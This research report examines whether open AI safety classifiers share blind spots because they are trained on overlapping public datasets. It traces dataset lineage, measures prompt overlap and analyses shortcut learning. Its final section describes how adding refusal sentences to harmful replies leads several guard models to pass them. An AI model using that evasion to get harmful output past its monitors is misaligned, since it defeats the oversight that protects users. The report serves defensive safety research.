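# Shared blind spots in open safety classifiers trained on the same public datasets

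## What safety classifiers do and why shared blind spots would matter

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It runs alongside the target model, the language model that answers users. When the guard model flags a request or a reply as harmful, the application can block it. Meta, Google, IBM and several other organisations publish the weights of their guard models, so anyone can download and run them. Many of these open models were trained on the same few public collections of harmful prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety training). They may therefore share gaps, so that a harmful request that gets past one of them gets past the others too.

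The main open families are Meta's Llama Guard, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Their ages vary considerably. WildGuard dates from June 2024, while Llama Guard 4 came out in April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025). Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard followed that autumn. IBM has since released guardian models with Granite 4.1, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) documents a June 2026 release. ShieldGemma's text classifier is still the first version, since Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* describes the second as an image model.

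### Where a guard model sits

Developers train target models to refuse harmful requests. A guard model adds a separate check, so a deployment does not rely only on the target model's own behaviour (*HaloGuard 1.0*, 2026). *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in its own test, adding its classifier to a chat interface as a filter reduced the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 79.8% to 2.4%.

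An input guard checks the prompt before the target model answers, so the application can block the prompt, log it or send it for further review. Blocking it also saves the cost of running the target model. An output guard checks the reply. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, written in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that checking the reply matters most when an innocent-looking request produces a harmful answer. Some products use only one of the two guards, and some guard models can score a prompt and its reply in a single call.

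Chatbots usually show a reply word by word, but if an output guard can only check a complete reply, the application has to hold the text back until the reply is finished. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard avoids this delay by scoring each token (a word or piece of a word) as the target model produces it, so the application can cut off a reply partway through. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents another open guard that does the same.

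Judging a prompt and judging a reply are different tasks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines the first as deciding whether the user's request is unsafe, and the second as deciding whether the response is unsafe given the prompt. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions and the target model declines, the prompt is unsafe and the reply is safe. Rao and colleagues added a third task, detecting refusals, because a harmless reply can still fail the user. Their example is the question of how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), which a target model might answer with a lecture on violence.

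### How developers build one

A safety classifier starts from a harm policy, a written list of harm categories with guidance on what is allowed in each. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later guard models follow. Its policy had six categories, including violence and hate, criminal planning, and suicide and self-harm. The researchers took opening prompts from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic and had one of Meta's internal models write replies, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, which usually attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, then labelled the prompts and replies under the policy.

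This produced 13,997 labelled pairs. Inan and colleagues used three quarters of them to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, which means they continued training an existing language model on a small specialised set. The run took 500 steps, about one pass through the data. Coverage was very uneven, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning, 166 under guns and illegal weapons, and 89 under suicide and self-harm.

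Labelled examples matter so much because, in the traditional method, the classifier never sees the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that it has to infer the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. Llama Guard and Granite Guardian are partial exceptions, since Llama Guard's input includes the policy's categories and Granite Guardian's includes a definition of the risk, but labelled examples still affect what they flag. Even the mix of examples matters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that when the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set was doubled, the model began to pass some borderline texts that it had previously flagged.

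OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy supplied at run time and reasons about whether the text breaks it, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. This approach takes more time and computing power, and OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform it.

Most guard models give their verdict as a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and behind the word is a number. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Granite Guardian*, describe the usual calculation. The language model assigns a raw score to each possible next word. If *u* is the raw score of "unsafe" and *v* that of "safe", the harm score is

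*s* = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*v*)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. The application flags the text when *s* reaches a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches more harmful text and also blocks more harmless text. No single setting suits everyone, and *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the paper on Google's image classifier, criticises existing classifiers that return a bare verdict and leave developers no threshold to adjust.

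### Counting the errors

Suppose that a guard model checks 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. The figures are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged as unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The 20 harmful prompts labelled safe are misses, or false negatives. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the model flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Even a rate that low produces many false alarms when most traffic is harmless. Precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, is only 80 out of 125, or 64%.

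F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. Papers often multiply it by 100. If a lower threshold caught 90 harmful prompts but also flagged 135 harmless ones, recall would rise to 90% and F1 would drop to 0.55. Whether that is a bad trade depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that a consumer chat service can tolerate a few misses to avoid interrupting harmless conversations, whereas a clinical tool or a child-safety system should accept more false alarms.

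Qwen3Guard shows how much such a choice can matter. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The 8-billion-parameter version uses the same weights in both modes, but on the prompts of ToxicChat, a public test set, it scores an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another public set, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The Qwen team says such comparisons are difficult partly because datasets follow different harm policies, so a prompt labeled harmful in one dataset may be considered acceptable in another.

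Whether a classifier has missed something depends on the policy it is judged against. Qwen3Guard's policy covers copyright violation, for example, but the six categories of the original Llama Guard do not. If the original Llama Guard passes a request to reproduce a whole novel, that result is consistent with its policy. Researchers have to rule out cases like this before claiming that two guard models share a blind spot.

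F1 and recall also don't show which prompts a model misses. A second guard model with the same figures as in the table might miss the same 20 prompts or 20 entirely different ones. That difference is why a developer who plans to run both models would care which data each was trained on.

### Why developers reuse public data

Labelled examples of harm are expensive. For Granite Guardian, IBM hired an annotation company to label 7,000 pairs of prompts and replies. Three people judged each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe, making 42,000 judgements, not counting labels for finer harm categories. Harmful replies are also scarce. When Padhi and colleagues ran an early version of Granite Guardian on the roughly 11,000 pairs still unlabelled, it flagged only 409 replies as harmful. The Qwen team also found harmful replies scarce, so it used base models, which have not had safety training,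 to write some.

Labeling is also unpleasant, and people disagree about the answers. NVIDIA told its annotators to skip very graphic images for their own safety. For WildGuard's test set, Rao and colleagues had three people judge each item and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether a reply was. A new developer who labels from scratch has to go through all of this again.

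The most realistic examples would come from conversations with commercial chatbots, but these contain private information and companies rarely release them. WildGuard's training set includes prompts taken directly from two public collections of real conversations, but they make up only 1,888 of its 86,759 items, about 2%.

Developers therefore reuse public data. Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and WildGuard all use prompts from Anthropic's public data. Newer projects build on these classifiers and their data. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) trains small classifiers on WildGuard's data to copy the judgements of Llama Guard 3. HaloGuard 2.0 generates its own English examples from a written set of principles but takes its multilingual ones from a public set. In this report, "public pool" means these openly released datasets taken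 together.

### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about the public pool has five steps.

1. The training data of different guard models overlap.
2. Overlapping data teach the models the same cues for telling harmful text from harmless.
3. The models therefore miss the same harmful inputs.
4. Misses that coincide weaken a layered defence, in which several safeguards work together so that one may catch what another misses.
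5. Training the models on different data would make their misses coincide less often.

In this argument, a shared blind spot is a kind of harmful input that several guard models miss together more often than their separate miss rates would predict. Layered defence is standard among AI developers. OpenAI, for example, combines safety training in the target model with classifiers on inputs and outputs, and calls this defence in depth. If the argument holds, some of those layers add less protection than their individual test scores suggest, but any one of its premises could be false.

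Even where training sets overlap, the overlap might be too small to matter. The Qwen team assembled more than 1.19 million examples, many of them machine-generated, and had several Qwen models vote on labels for those that had none. A few thousand prompts from the public pool might have little influence in a set that large.

Two teams that start from the same prompts also don't necessarily train their classifiers to make the same judgments. The Llama Guard and Granite Guardian teams both replaced the original replies in Anthropic's data with newly generated ones and had their own annotators label the results under their own policies. They also fine-tuned different language models, each with its own prior training. Some developers also try to stop their classifiers from relying on misleading cues. For example, the Qwen team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the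 model would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

Guard models might also miss the same inputs for reasons unrelated to shared data. Some requests are hard for any classifier, perhaps because the harmful purpose is well hidden or because the harm depends on facts outside the text, and two models with no training examples in common could both miss them. Evidence of shared misses would therefore support the third premise without showing that the public pool caused them, and a remedy aimed at the pool might not reduce them.

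The harm from a shared blind spot depends on how the classifiers are combined. If either of two guard models can block a prompt, each can catch what the other misses, except where they share a blind spot. For areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI describes using small, fast classifiers to select content for a slower reasoning model to review. The slower model never receives what the fast ones miss, so sharing their blind spots does no further harm. An input guard and an output guard check different text, so a disguised request may get past the first even though the second can easily recognize the reply as harmful.

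Training on different data might not help either. If the models miss the same requests because those requests are hard to classify, adding new but easy examples will not make their errors differ. A guard model trained without the public datasets might also be a worse classifier, and two weak models with unrelated errors can let through more harmful requests than two strong models that tend to err together.

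## Which public datasets the open classifiers share

The argument's first premise is that different guard models have overlapping training data. The main evidence is developers' own papers, which show that many open guard models use prompts from the same Anthropic releases, either directly or through a later dataset that copied them. The papers give much less detail on how many examples any two models share, and that number also depends on what counts as overlap.

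### Five kinds of overlap

In the simplest kind of overlap, two training sets contain the same text with the same label. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model of the same name that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. Its training data includes 6,000 prompts from WildGuard's training set, with their original labels, along with other public data. Those prompts make up 12% of GSPR's training examples but 7% of WildGuard's, so the percentage of overlap depends on which model's training set it is measured against.

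Classifiers can also share text through pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from a very large amount of text. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checked 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public set of harmful questions with answers, against a collection of safety text used for pretraining and found 196 of them, 185 as exact matches. A guard model built from a language model pretrained on such a collection would have been trained on BeaverTails prompts even if its developer never chose BeaverTails.

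Two datasets can also contain the same prompts with different replies or labels. For WildGuard, Rao and colleagues took 3,099 prompts from the training set of NVIDIA's Aegis and had GPT-4 relabel them. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) reused conversations from BeaverTails and from WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. They changed the policy that came with each conversation, so the same conversation could be unsafe in one training example and safe in another. Their system is a reward model, which scores replies while another model is being trained, not a guard model. Two classifiers whose training data overlaps in this way may learn to label the same requests differently.

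Translations and rewrites change the wording of a request but keep its meaning. A translation may share almost no words with the original, and a rewrite might place the request inside a story or a role-play. Rao and colleagues produced many of WildGuard's prompts by rewriting requests with a method called WildTeaming. It uses a language model to extract jailbreak tactics from real conversations, then applies between two and seven of them, picked at random, to a plain request. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that WildGuardMix and another public set, WildJailbreak, were built partly from the same collection of conversations.

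Datasets with no text in common can still have labels from the same model. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a guard model for finance, medicine and law, reports that GPT-4 supplied labels for the HarmBench classifiers and for part of the data behind MD-Judge. These classifiers all check replies. GPT-4 also labelled much of WildGuard's data, so a kind of request that it misjudges could mislead all of these models. When Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human votes on 500 items, the two agreed on 92% of prompts but only 82% of replies.

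Different datasets can also contain examples generated by the same model. Li and colleagues report that Mistral-7B generated the replies in Aegis. Choi and colleagues used a version of Mistral-7B to generate harmful replies for ExpGuard.

Developers can also use the same harm taxonomy, the list of categories they follow when deciding which examples to collect. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter guard model from the software company ServiceNow. Language models generated its training examples, but its harm categories come from SALAD-Bench, the public benchmark that includes MD-Judge. A 2021 classification of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues inspired the categories in both WildGuard and ExpGuard. If a shared taxonomy has no category for a harm, every developer who uses the taxonomy is likely to collect few examples of that harm.

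### Where the public pool comes from

Much of the public data derives from HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022. The name stands for "helpful and harmless" and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's choices between replies. The dataset contains conversations in which people wanted help and others in which they tried to get harmful replies out of the model. Anthropic also released a separate collection of red-teaming conversations.

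BeaverTails comes from PKU-Alignment, a research group at Peking University. Its prompts derive from HH-RLHF, as *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. *RSafe* (2025), a paper on another guard model, reports more than 16,000 prompts. Li and colleagues count 333,963 question-and-answer pairs in the safety part of the dataset, or roughly 20 answers per question. A guard model trained on BeaverTails is therefore trained on far fewer distinct requests than the size of the dataset suggests. A companion dataset, SafeRLHF, uses the same pool of prompts but records which of two replies is safer.

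NVIDIA's Aegis also contains HH-RLHF prompts, including the 3,099 that Rao and colleagues reused. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh and Varshney, 2025) describes a larger successor with 34,248 examples of people interacting with language models, with safety labels from human annotators and a "jury" of several language models. Choi and colleagues trace the prompts in Aegis 2.0 to HH-RLHF and several other public sets, including Do Anything Now, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a model should refuse.

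HH-RLHF prompts reached ExpGuard both directly and through Aegis 2.0. Choi and colleagues started with 30,007 prompts from Aegis 2.0 and added 42,537 from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Removing near-duplicates left 21,734 from Aegis 2.0 and only 6,427 from HH-RLHF. The paper gives only the totals, so the discarded HH-RLHF prompts could have duplicated one another or prompts already in Aegis 2.0. Either way, a developer who adds one public dataset to another may gain much less new material than their sizes suggest.

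A second group of datasets comes from logs of real conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with various chatbots, and WildChat contains a similar number. ToxicChat contains just over 10,000 prompts that people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot.

LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat influenced WildGuard's training set mostly indirectly. The set contains few prompts copied from these two chat logs, but the logs supplied the jailbreak tactics for WildTeaming, which Rao and colleagues used to write more than 31,000 of WildGuard's prompts.

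Choi and colleagues took about 9,000 prompts from the same two logs for ExpGuard. Both teams used OpenAI's moderation classifier to sort the logged prompts into harmful and harmless. That classifier is poor at recognising disguised requests, and in Choi and colleagues' tests it scored an F1 of only 12.1 on WildGuard's test prompts. A jailbreak that it missed could have entered WildGuard's training data as a harmless example. ExpGuard was partly protected from this error because three other language models later labelled its examples.

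Later projects such as GSPR and the reward model that Jiang and colleagues published in June 2026 use WildGuardMix. They therefore also use some of the older data, since WildGuardMix includes prompts from HH-RLHF, Aegis and the chat logs.

### What individual guard models trained on

The table below lists the public text used to train ten guard models and who or what labelled it. The entries for Aegis-Guard, ShieldGemma, BeaverDam and MD-Judge are based on summaries by Choi and colleagues. The entry for GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, is based on Li and colleagues.

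| Guard model | Public text in its training data | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Anthropic's prompts, with new replies | Meta's red team |
| Granite Guardian | Anthropic's prompts, with new replies | Annotators hired by IBM |
| Aegis-Guard | Aegis | Human annotators |
| ShieldGemma | HH-RLHF, alongside synthetic examples | Human annotators |
| WildGuard | HH-RLHF, Anthropic's red-teaming set, LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat | GPT-4 and OpenAI's moderation classifier |
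| BeaverDam | BeaverTails | Human annotators |
| MD-Judge | Several open safety datasets | GPT-4 for the jailbreak examples |
| GuardReasoner | Several benchmarks, more than 127,000 examples | Labels from the benchmarks, with reasoning written by GPT-4o |
| ExpGuard | Aegis 2.0, HH-RLHF, Do Anything Now, LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat | Majority vote of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max |
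| GSPR | Aegis, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, OR-Bench, GuardSet-X | Labels from those datasets |

Anthropic's prompts are by far the most common source. Llama Guard, Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and ExpGuard use them directly. Aegis-Guard gets them through Aegis, BeaverDam through BeaverTails, and GSPR through several of its sources. The two chat logs are also common sources. WildGuard and ExpGuard use them directly, and models trained on WildGuardMix, such as GSPR, get them indirectly.

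Two developers can name the same source but use different prompts from it. Suppose each picks 4,000 prompts at random from a pool of 40,000. On average they will have 4,000 × 4,000 / 40,000 = 400 prompts in common, or 10% of each set. They might also pick from different parts of the pool. Of the 9,491 prompts that Rao and colleagues took from Anthropic's releases, 6,000 were harmless ones from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, so a model trained only on the harmlessness part would share none of those 6,000.

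The labels differ too, since Meta, IBM and the WildGuard team each labeled Anthropic's prompts themselves. For GSPR, however, Li and colleagues took about 61% of the roughly 49,000 training examples from Aegis, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, and rewarded the model for reproducing those datasets' labels.

A list of datasets can also leave out what a guard model learned from another model. NVIDIA made Aegis-Guard by fine-tuning Llama Guard, so Aegis-Guard started with what Llama Guard had learned from Meta's labelled examples. The two models would have this training in common even if the Aegis dataset contained no Anthropic prompts.

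Even a modest amount of public data can affect a classifier. Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without its human-written prompts, which came from Aegis 2.0 and HH-RLHF and made up about half of the dataset. Its average F1 for prompts on public benchmarks fell from 85.7 to 81.3, while its score on their own test of specialised requests barely changed. Part of that drop may reflect less familiarity with the benchmarks, since one of them is the test split of Aegis 2.0, but the result suggests that the removed prompts influenced which requests ExpGuard flagged.

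Newer models may depend less on the public pool, either because their training sets are very large, like Qwen3Guard's, or because language models wrote the examples. The data section of the AprielGuard paper describes the model's roughly 328,000 training examples as entirely synthetic, but the abstract mentions a mix of open and synthetic data, so the model may still use some of the public pool.

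### How much of the text matches

Choi and colleagues measured how closely their full dataset, ExpGuardMix, resembles three public ones. They used MiniLM, a small language model, to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Prompts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

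cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where *a* and *b* are the two embeddings. Its value is 1 if they point the same way and falls as they diverge.

For each prompt in ExpGuardMix, the researchers found the most similar prompt in the other dataset. They counted the ExpGuardMix prompt as overlapping if the similarity was above 0.9, a strict threshold intended to find near-duplicates. The overlap ratio is the share of ExpGuardMix prompts that overlap.

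| Dataset compared with ExpGuardMix | Overlapping prompts |
|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 5.1% |
| SALAD-Bench | 5.7% |
| BeaverTails | 18.6% |

Choi and colleagues attribute the higher figure for BeaverTails to the HH-RLHF prompts that both datasets use. This is plausible, but they did not report how many of the matching prompts came from HH-RLHF.

The 18.6% overlap probably understates how much of ExpGuard's general-purpose data resembles BeaverTails. Of the 58,928 prompts in ExpGuardMix, 22,182 are new ones about finance, medicine and law. If none of these match anything in BeaverTails, then about 30% of the other 36,746 do.

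The two teams had many sources in common, but the figure for WildGuardMix is low because about 87% of WildGuard's training set is synthetic and most of its HH-RLHF prompts come from the helpfulness part, which Choi and colleagues did not sample directly. Datasets that share a source can therefore still contain mostly different text.

*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined whether public safety datasets cover the same subjects. It compared Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, a privacy-focused dataset from the company Gretel, and AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Two of the researchers had helped create Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix.

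The team also used MiniLM embeddings, but compressed them to two dimensions and sorted the prompts into six clusters. GPT-4 then named each cluster from a few sample prompts. The datasets were spread unevenly across the clusters. Gretel's prompts concentrated on privacy, for example, and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. The median prompt length was between 55 and 136 characters in Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate, but over 700 in WildGuardMix and Gretel's set.

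These results suggest that the public datasets differ in the kinds of prompts they contain. A classifier that uses BeaverTails is trained mostly on short, direct questions, while one that uses WildGuardMix is also trained on many long, disguised ones. The difference in length is easy to verify and probably more reliable than the difference in directness.

The claim about subjects is weaker. In Rao and colleagues' own category counts, only about 4% of WildGuard's synthetic harmful training examples fall under mental health, the category closest to self-harm, while about 15% fall under social stereotypes and discrimination. The name GPT-4 gave to a cluster may therefore poorly describe what WildGuardMix contains.

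The study's main statistic also doesn't measure how different the datasets are. The silhouette score compares a prompt's average distance from the others in its cluster, *a*, with its average distance from the nearest other cluster, *b*:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

The score is near 1 when clusters are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. The team's average of 0.47 shows moderate separation between subjects, but a single cluster can contain prompts from all five datasets. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that compressing the embeddings loses information, and they used a looser standard of statistical significance than usual to include smaller datasets.

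### Why different wording can hide shared data

A low similarity score shows that two datasets contain few near-identical prompts. It doesn't show that they would teach two guard models different things.

Suppose one dataset contains a one-line request for instructions to forge a prescription, and another contains a jailbreak version of the same request inside a 700-character story about a pharmacist. Much of the second embedding will reflect the story, so the pair's similarity could easily fall below a threshold of 0.9. A translation might also fall below it if the embedding model handles one of the languages badly. In both cases, the two classifiers would have learned from the same request, but the overlap ratio would not count the two versions as a match.

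Choi and colleagues embedded only the prompts, so their comparison leaves out the labels. If GPT-4 labelled two completely different sets of requests and made the same kind of mistake in both, the measured overlap would be zero. Two teams could also label identical prompts under different policies, and the overlap would be high even though their classifiers had learned to classify prompts differently.

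Two datasets might also share a misleading feature. If most of the harmful prompts in both involve role-play, a classifier trained on either one could learn to treat role-play as a warning sign, even if the stories and requests all differ.

Similarity scores also can't detect what both datasets lack. Choi and colleagues give the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in the value assigned to a risky asset, so the request is for help hiding risk. Two datasets with no financial jargon would leave the same gap in a classifier's training even if they shared no prompts. An accurate map of the subjects each dataset covers may be more useful for finding shared blind spots than a count of duplicates.

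### How far the first premise holds

There is good evidence that open safety classifiers share sources of prompts. Anthropic's releases contributed to guard models from Meta, IBM, Google, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI, as well as to several academic projects. The evidence that the classifiers share identical training examples is much weaker, because many of the developers wrote new replies, assigned new labels or added large amounts of synthetic text. Measured matches between ExpGuardMix and other public sets range from about 5% to 19%.

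The case for shared blind spots is clearest for models that take whole sections of an existing dataset, including the labels. GSPR shares at least 6,000 labelled prompts with WildGuard and draws on the same dataset as BeaverDam. The case is less certain for Llama Guard and WildGuard, which both used Anthropic's prompts but with different replies and labels.

Outsiders can't count the examples that many guard models share, because the training data isn't public. In 2024, Rao and colleagues compared nine moderation models with open weights and found that only Aegis-Guard, BeaverDam and WildGuard also had open training data. The data was not open for Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2, MD-Judge, the HarmBench classifiers and two classifiers from the company LibrAI. The ExpGuard and GSPR teams have since released their code and data. Choi and colleagues could not redistribute the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M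 because of its licence, so they explain how to get them from the original provider.

According to Meta's paper, the prompts used to train Llama Guard came from Anthropic's data. Anyone can download that data and WildGuard's training set, but Meta has kept Llama Guard's final training set private, so nobody outside the company can work out how many prompts the two training sets share.

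## How a pattern in the training data becomes a shared error

The argument's second premise is that guard models trained on overlapping data learn the same cues. The best-studied way this can happen is shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a surface feature that predicts the label in its training data but doesn't itself make a text harmful. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, gives the words "vulnerability" and "exploit" as examples. Both are common in safety datasets, but security engineers also use them in harmless questions.

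### A worked example

In this invented example, a training set contains 1,000 unsafe prompts and 1,000 safe ones, and a cue, such as a particular word, appears in them as follows.

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 900 | 100 |
| Safe prompts | 50 | 950 |

A classifier that flags a prompt whenever the cue is present correctly labels 900 unsafe and 950 safe prompts, or 1,850 of the 2,000, an accuracy of 92.5%. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%. It misses the 100 unsafe prompts that lack the cue. A small network, a large network and a hand-written filter would all miss the same 100 prompts if they applied this rule, because the rule depends only on whether the cue is present.

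Testing the classifier on more prompts from the same dataset would not expose the problem, because the cue would be about as common in them. But if only 30% of harmful prompts from real users contained the cue, recall would drop to 30%.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) describe something similar in AI agents. They tested models on 289 attacks written to avoid obvious trigger words. An ordinary Llama 3 model refused 82.7% of them, but versions with extra training against attacks refused only 37.4% or 26.7%, depending on the training method. Mistral refused few of the attacks with or without the extra training. Because the study tested target models rather than guard models, the result is only a parallel.

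### Why training settles for a shortcut

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The usual loss for one example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. An untrained model that gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on every prompt.

A model that has learned only the cue gives "unsafe" a probability of 900/950, or about 0.95, whenever the cue is present. Its loss on each of the 900 unsafe prompts with the cue is therefore only 0.05, and also learning what makes them harmful would reduce that loss very little. On the 100 unsafe prompts without the cue, it gives "unsafe" a probability of 100/1,050, and its loss on each is about 2.35. The model could still learn what makes a prompt harmful from these, but a large network can memorise so few examples instead. *Generative Classifiers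 Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives this account of why classifiers rely on shortcuts.

Models also learn simple cues more easily than complicated ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for a small network. The real feature depends on a combination of inputs, while the shortcut is a linear pattern that eventually suppresses the real feature during training. The proof may not carry over to guard models, since developers usually build them from language models that already encode a good deal about meaning.

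Different language models can also learn the same shortcut. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. In the training data for such defences, the attack often comes late in the prompt. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often models refused the second. Ordinary versions of Llama 3 and Mistral refused it 4.0% and 2.3% of the time. After training with either of two defences, the rates ranged from 34.0% to 90.0%. Both models had apparently learned to treat whatever came last as an attack, though the errors measured here are false alarms rather than missed attacks.

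Even so, training on the same data doesn't guarantee the same shortcut. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar test items, but between 0.0% and 66.2% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". *The MultiBERTs* (2021) found more agreement in a similar comparison. On items where the usual shortcut gives the wrong answer, pairs of models agreed 88% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 82% if they didn't. In the worked example, two guard models might therefore both miss all 100 prompts, or one might learn enough about meaning to catch most of them.

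A cue in the data therefore makes a shortcut possible, but a trained model may not use it. *UNMASK* (2026) makes this distinction formally, defining a feature *a* as a possible shortcut to a label *y* if P(*y* | *a*) differs from P(*y*). The cue in the worked example fits this definition because it raises the probability of "unsafe" from 50% to 95%. A dataset may contain many such features. To find out which ones a model uses, researchers have to change a feature and see whether the verdict changes. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) adds that the change must leave the information relevant to safety intact. Otherwise, a different verdict may be correct.

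### Refusal wording and the "harmless" label

The most detailed study of a shortcut in guard models is about refusals. An output guard needs training examples of both harmful and harmless replies to harmful prompts. Developers often get the harmless replies from safety-trained language models, which tend to refuse, and the harmful ones from models without safety training. As a result, refusal wording appears almost only in replies labelled harmless.

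Labels that mark refusals as harmless can all be correct, since a genuine refusal is harmless. But a reply can contain refusal wording and still provide harmful content, and the training data include almost no replies of that kind. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildGuardMix contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, and that none of the 10,651 refusals among them is labeled harmful. The paper also reports that only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train, the training set behind GuardReasoner, are labeled harmful.

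These counts resemble the worked example. A rule that labelled every refusal harmless and every other reply harmful would be right for 89% of these replies in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train.

Feng and colleagues tested whether nine guard models from six families use this rule. They inserted a short refusal sentence at the beginning, middle or end of replies that people had labelled harmful, leaving the original text intact. They used three such sentences, based on common refusals in WildGuardMix. For comparison, they also tried three non-refusal sentences at the beginning of each reply.

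The table shows results on 282 harmful replies from WildGuard's test set, with the added sentence at the beginning. Each figure is the share of all 282 replies that a guard model originally flagged but passed after at least one of the three sentences was added.

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
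| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Without the refusal sentences, WildGuard flagged only 67.4% of the harmful replies, so adding them removed more than half of its correct detections. On 394 harmful replies from the Aegis 2.0 test set, the share rose to 54.8%. The comparison sentences had almost no effect on WildGuard, which rules out the explanation that any added text would have the same effect.

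For the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, the difference between refusals and other sentences is only about two percentage points, or six replies, which is weak evidence of a shortcut. Llama Guard 3's results were worse with the refusal at the end of a reply, reaching 39.1% for the 1B version and 23.9% for the 8B version on the Aegis 2.0 test set. But the researchers tried the comparison sentences only at the beginning, so it is unclear how much of this effect comes from refusal wording.

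Smaller models were generally easier to mislead. In the three model families with two sizes, the average difference between sizes across datasets and positions was 6 to 7.5 percentage points. A small guard model chosen to save time or money may be more vulnerable to this shortcut than a larger one from the same family.

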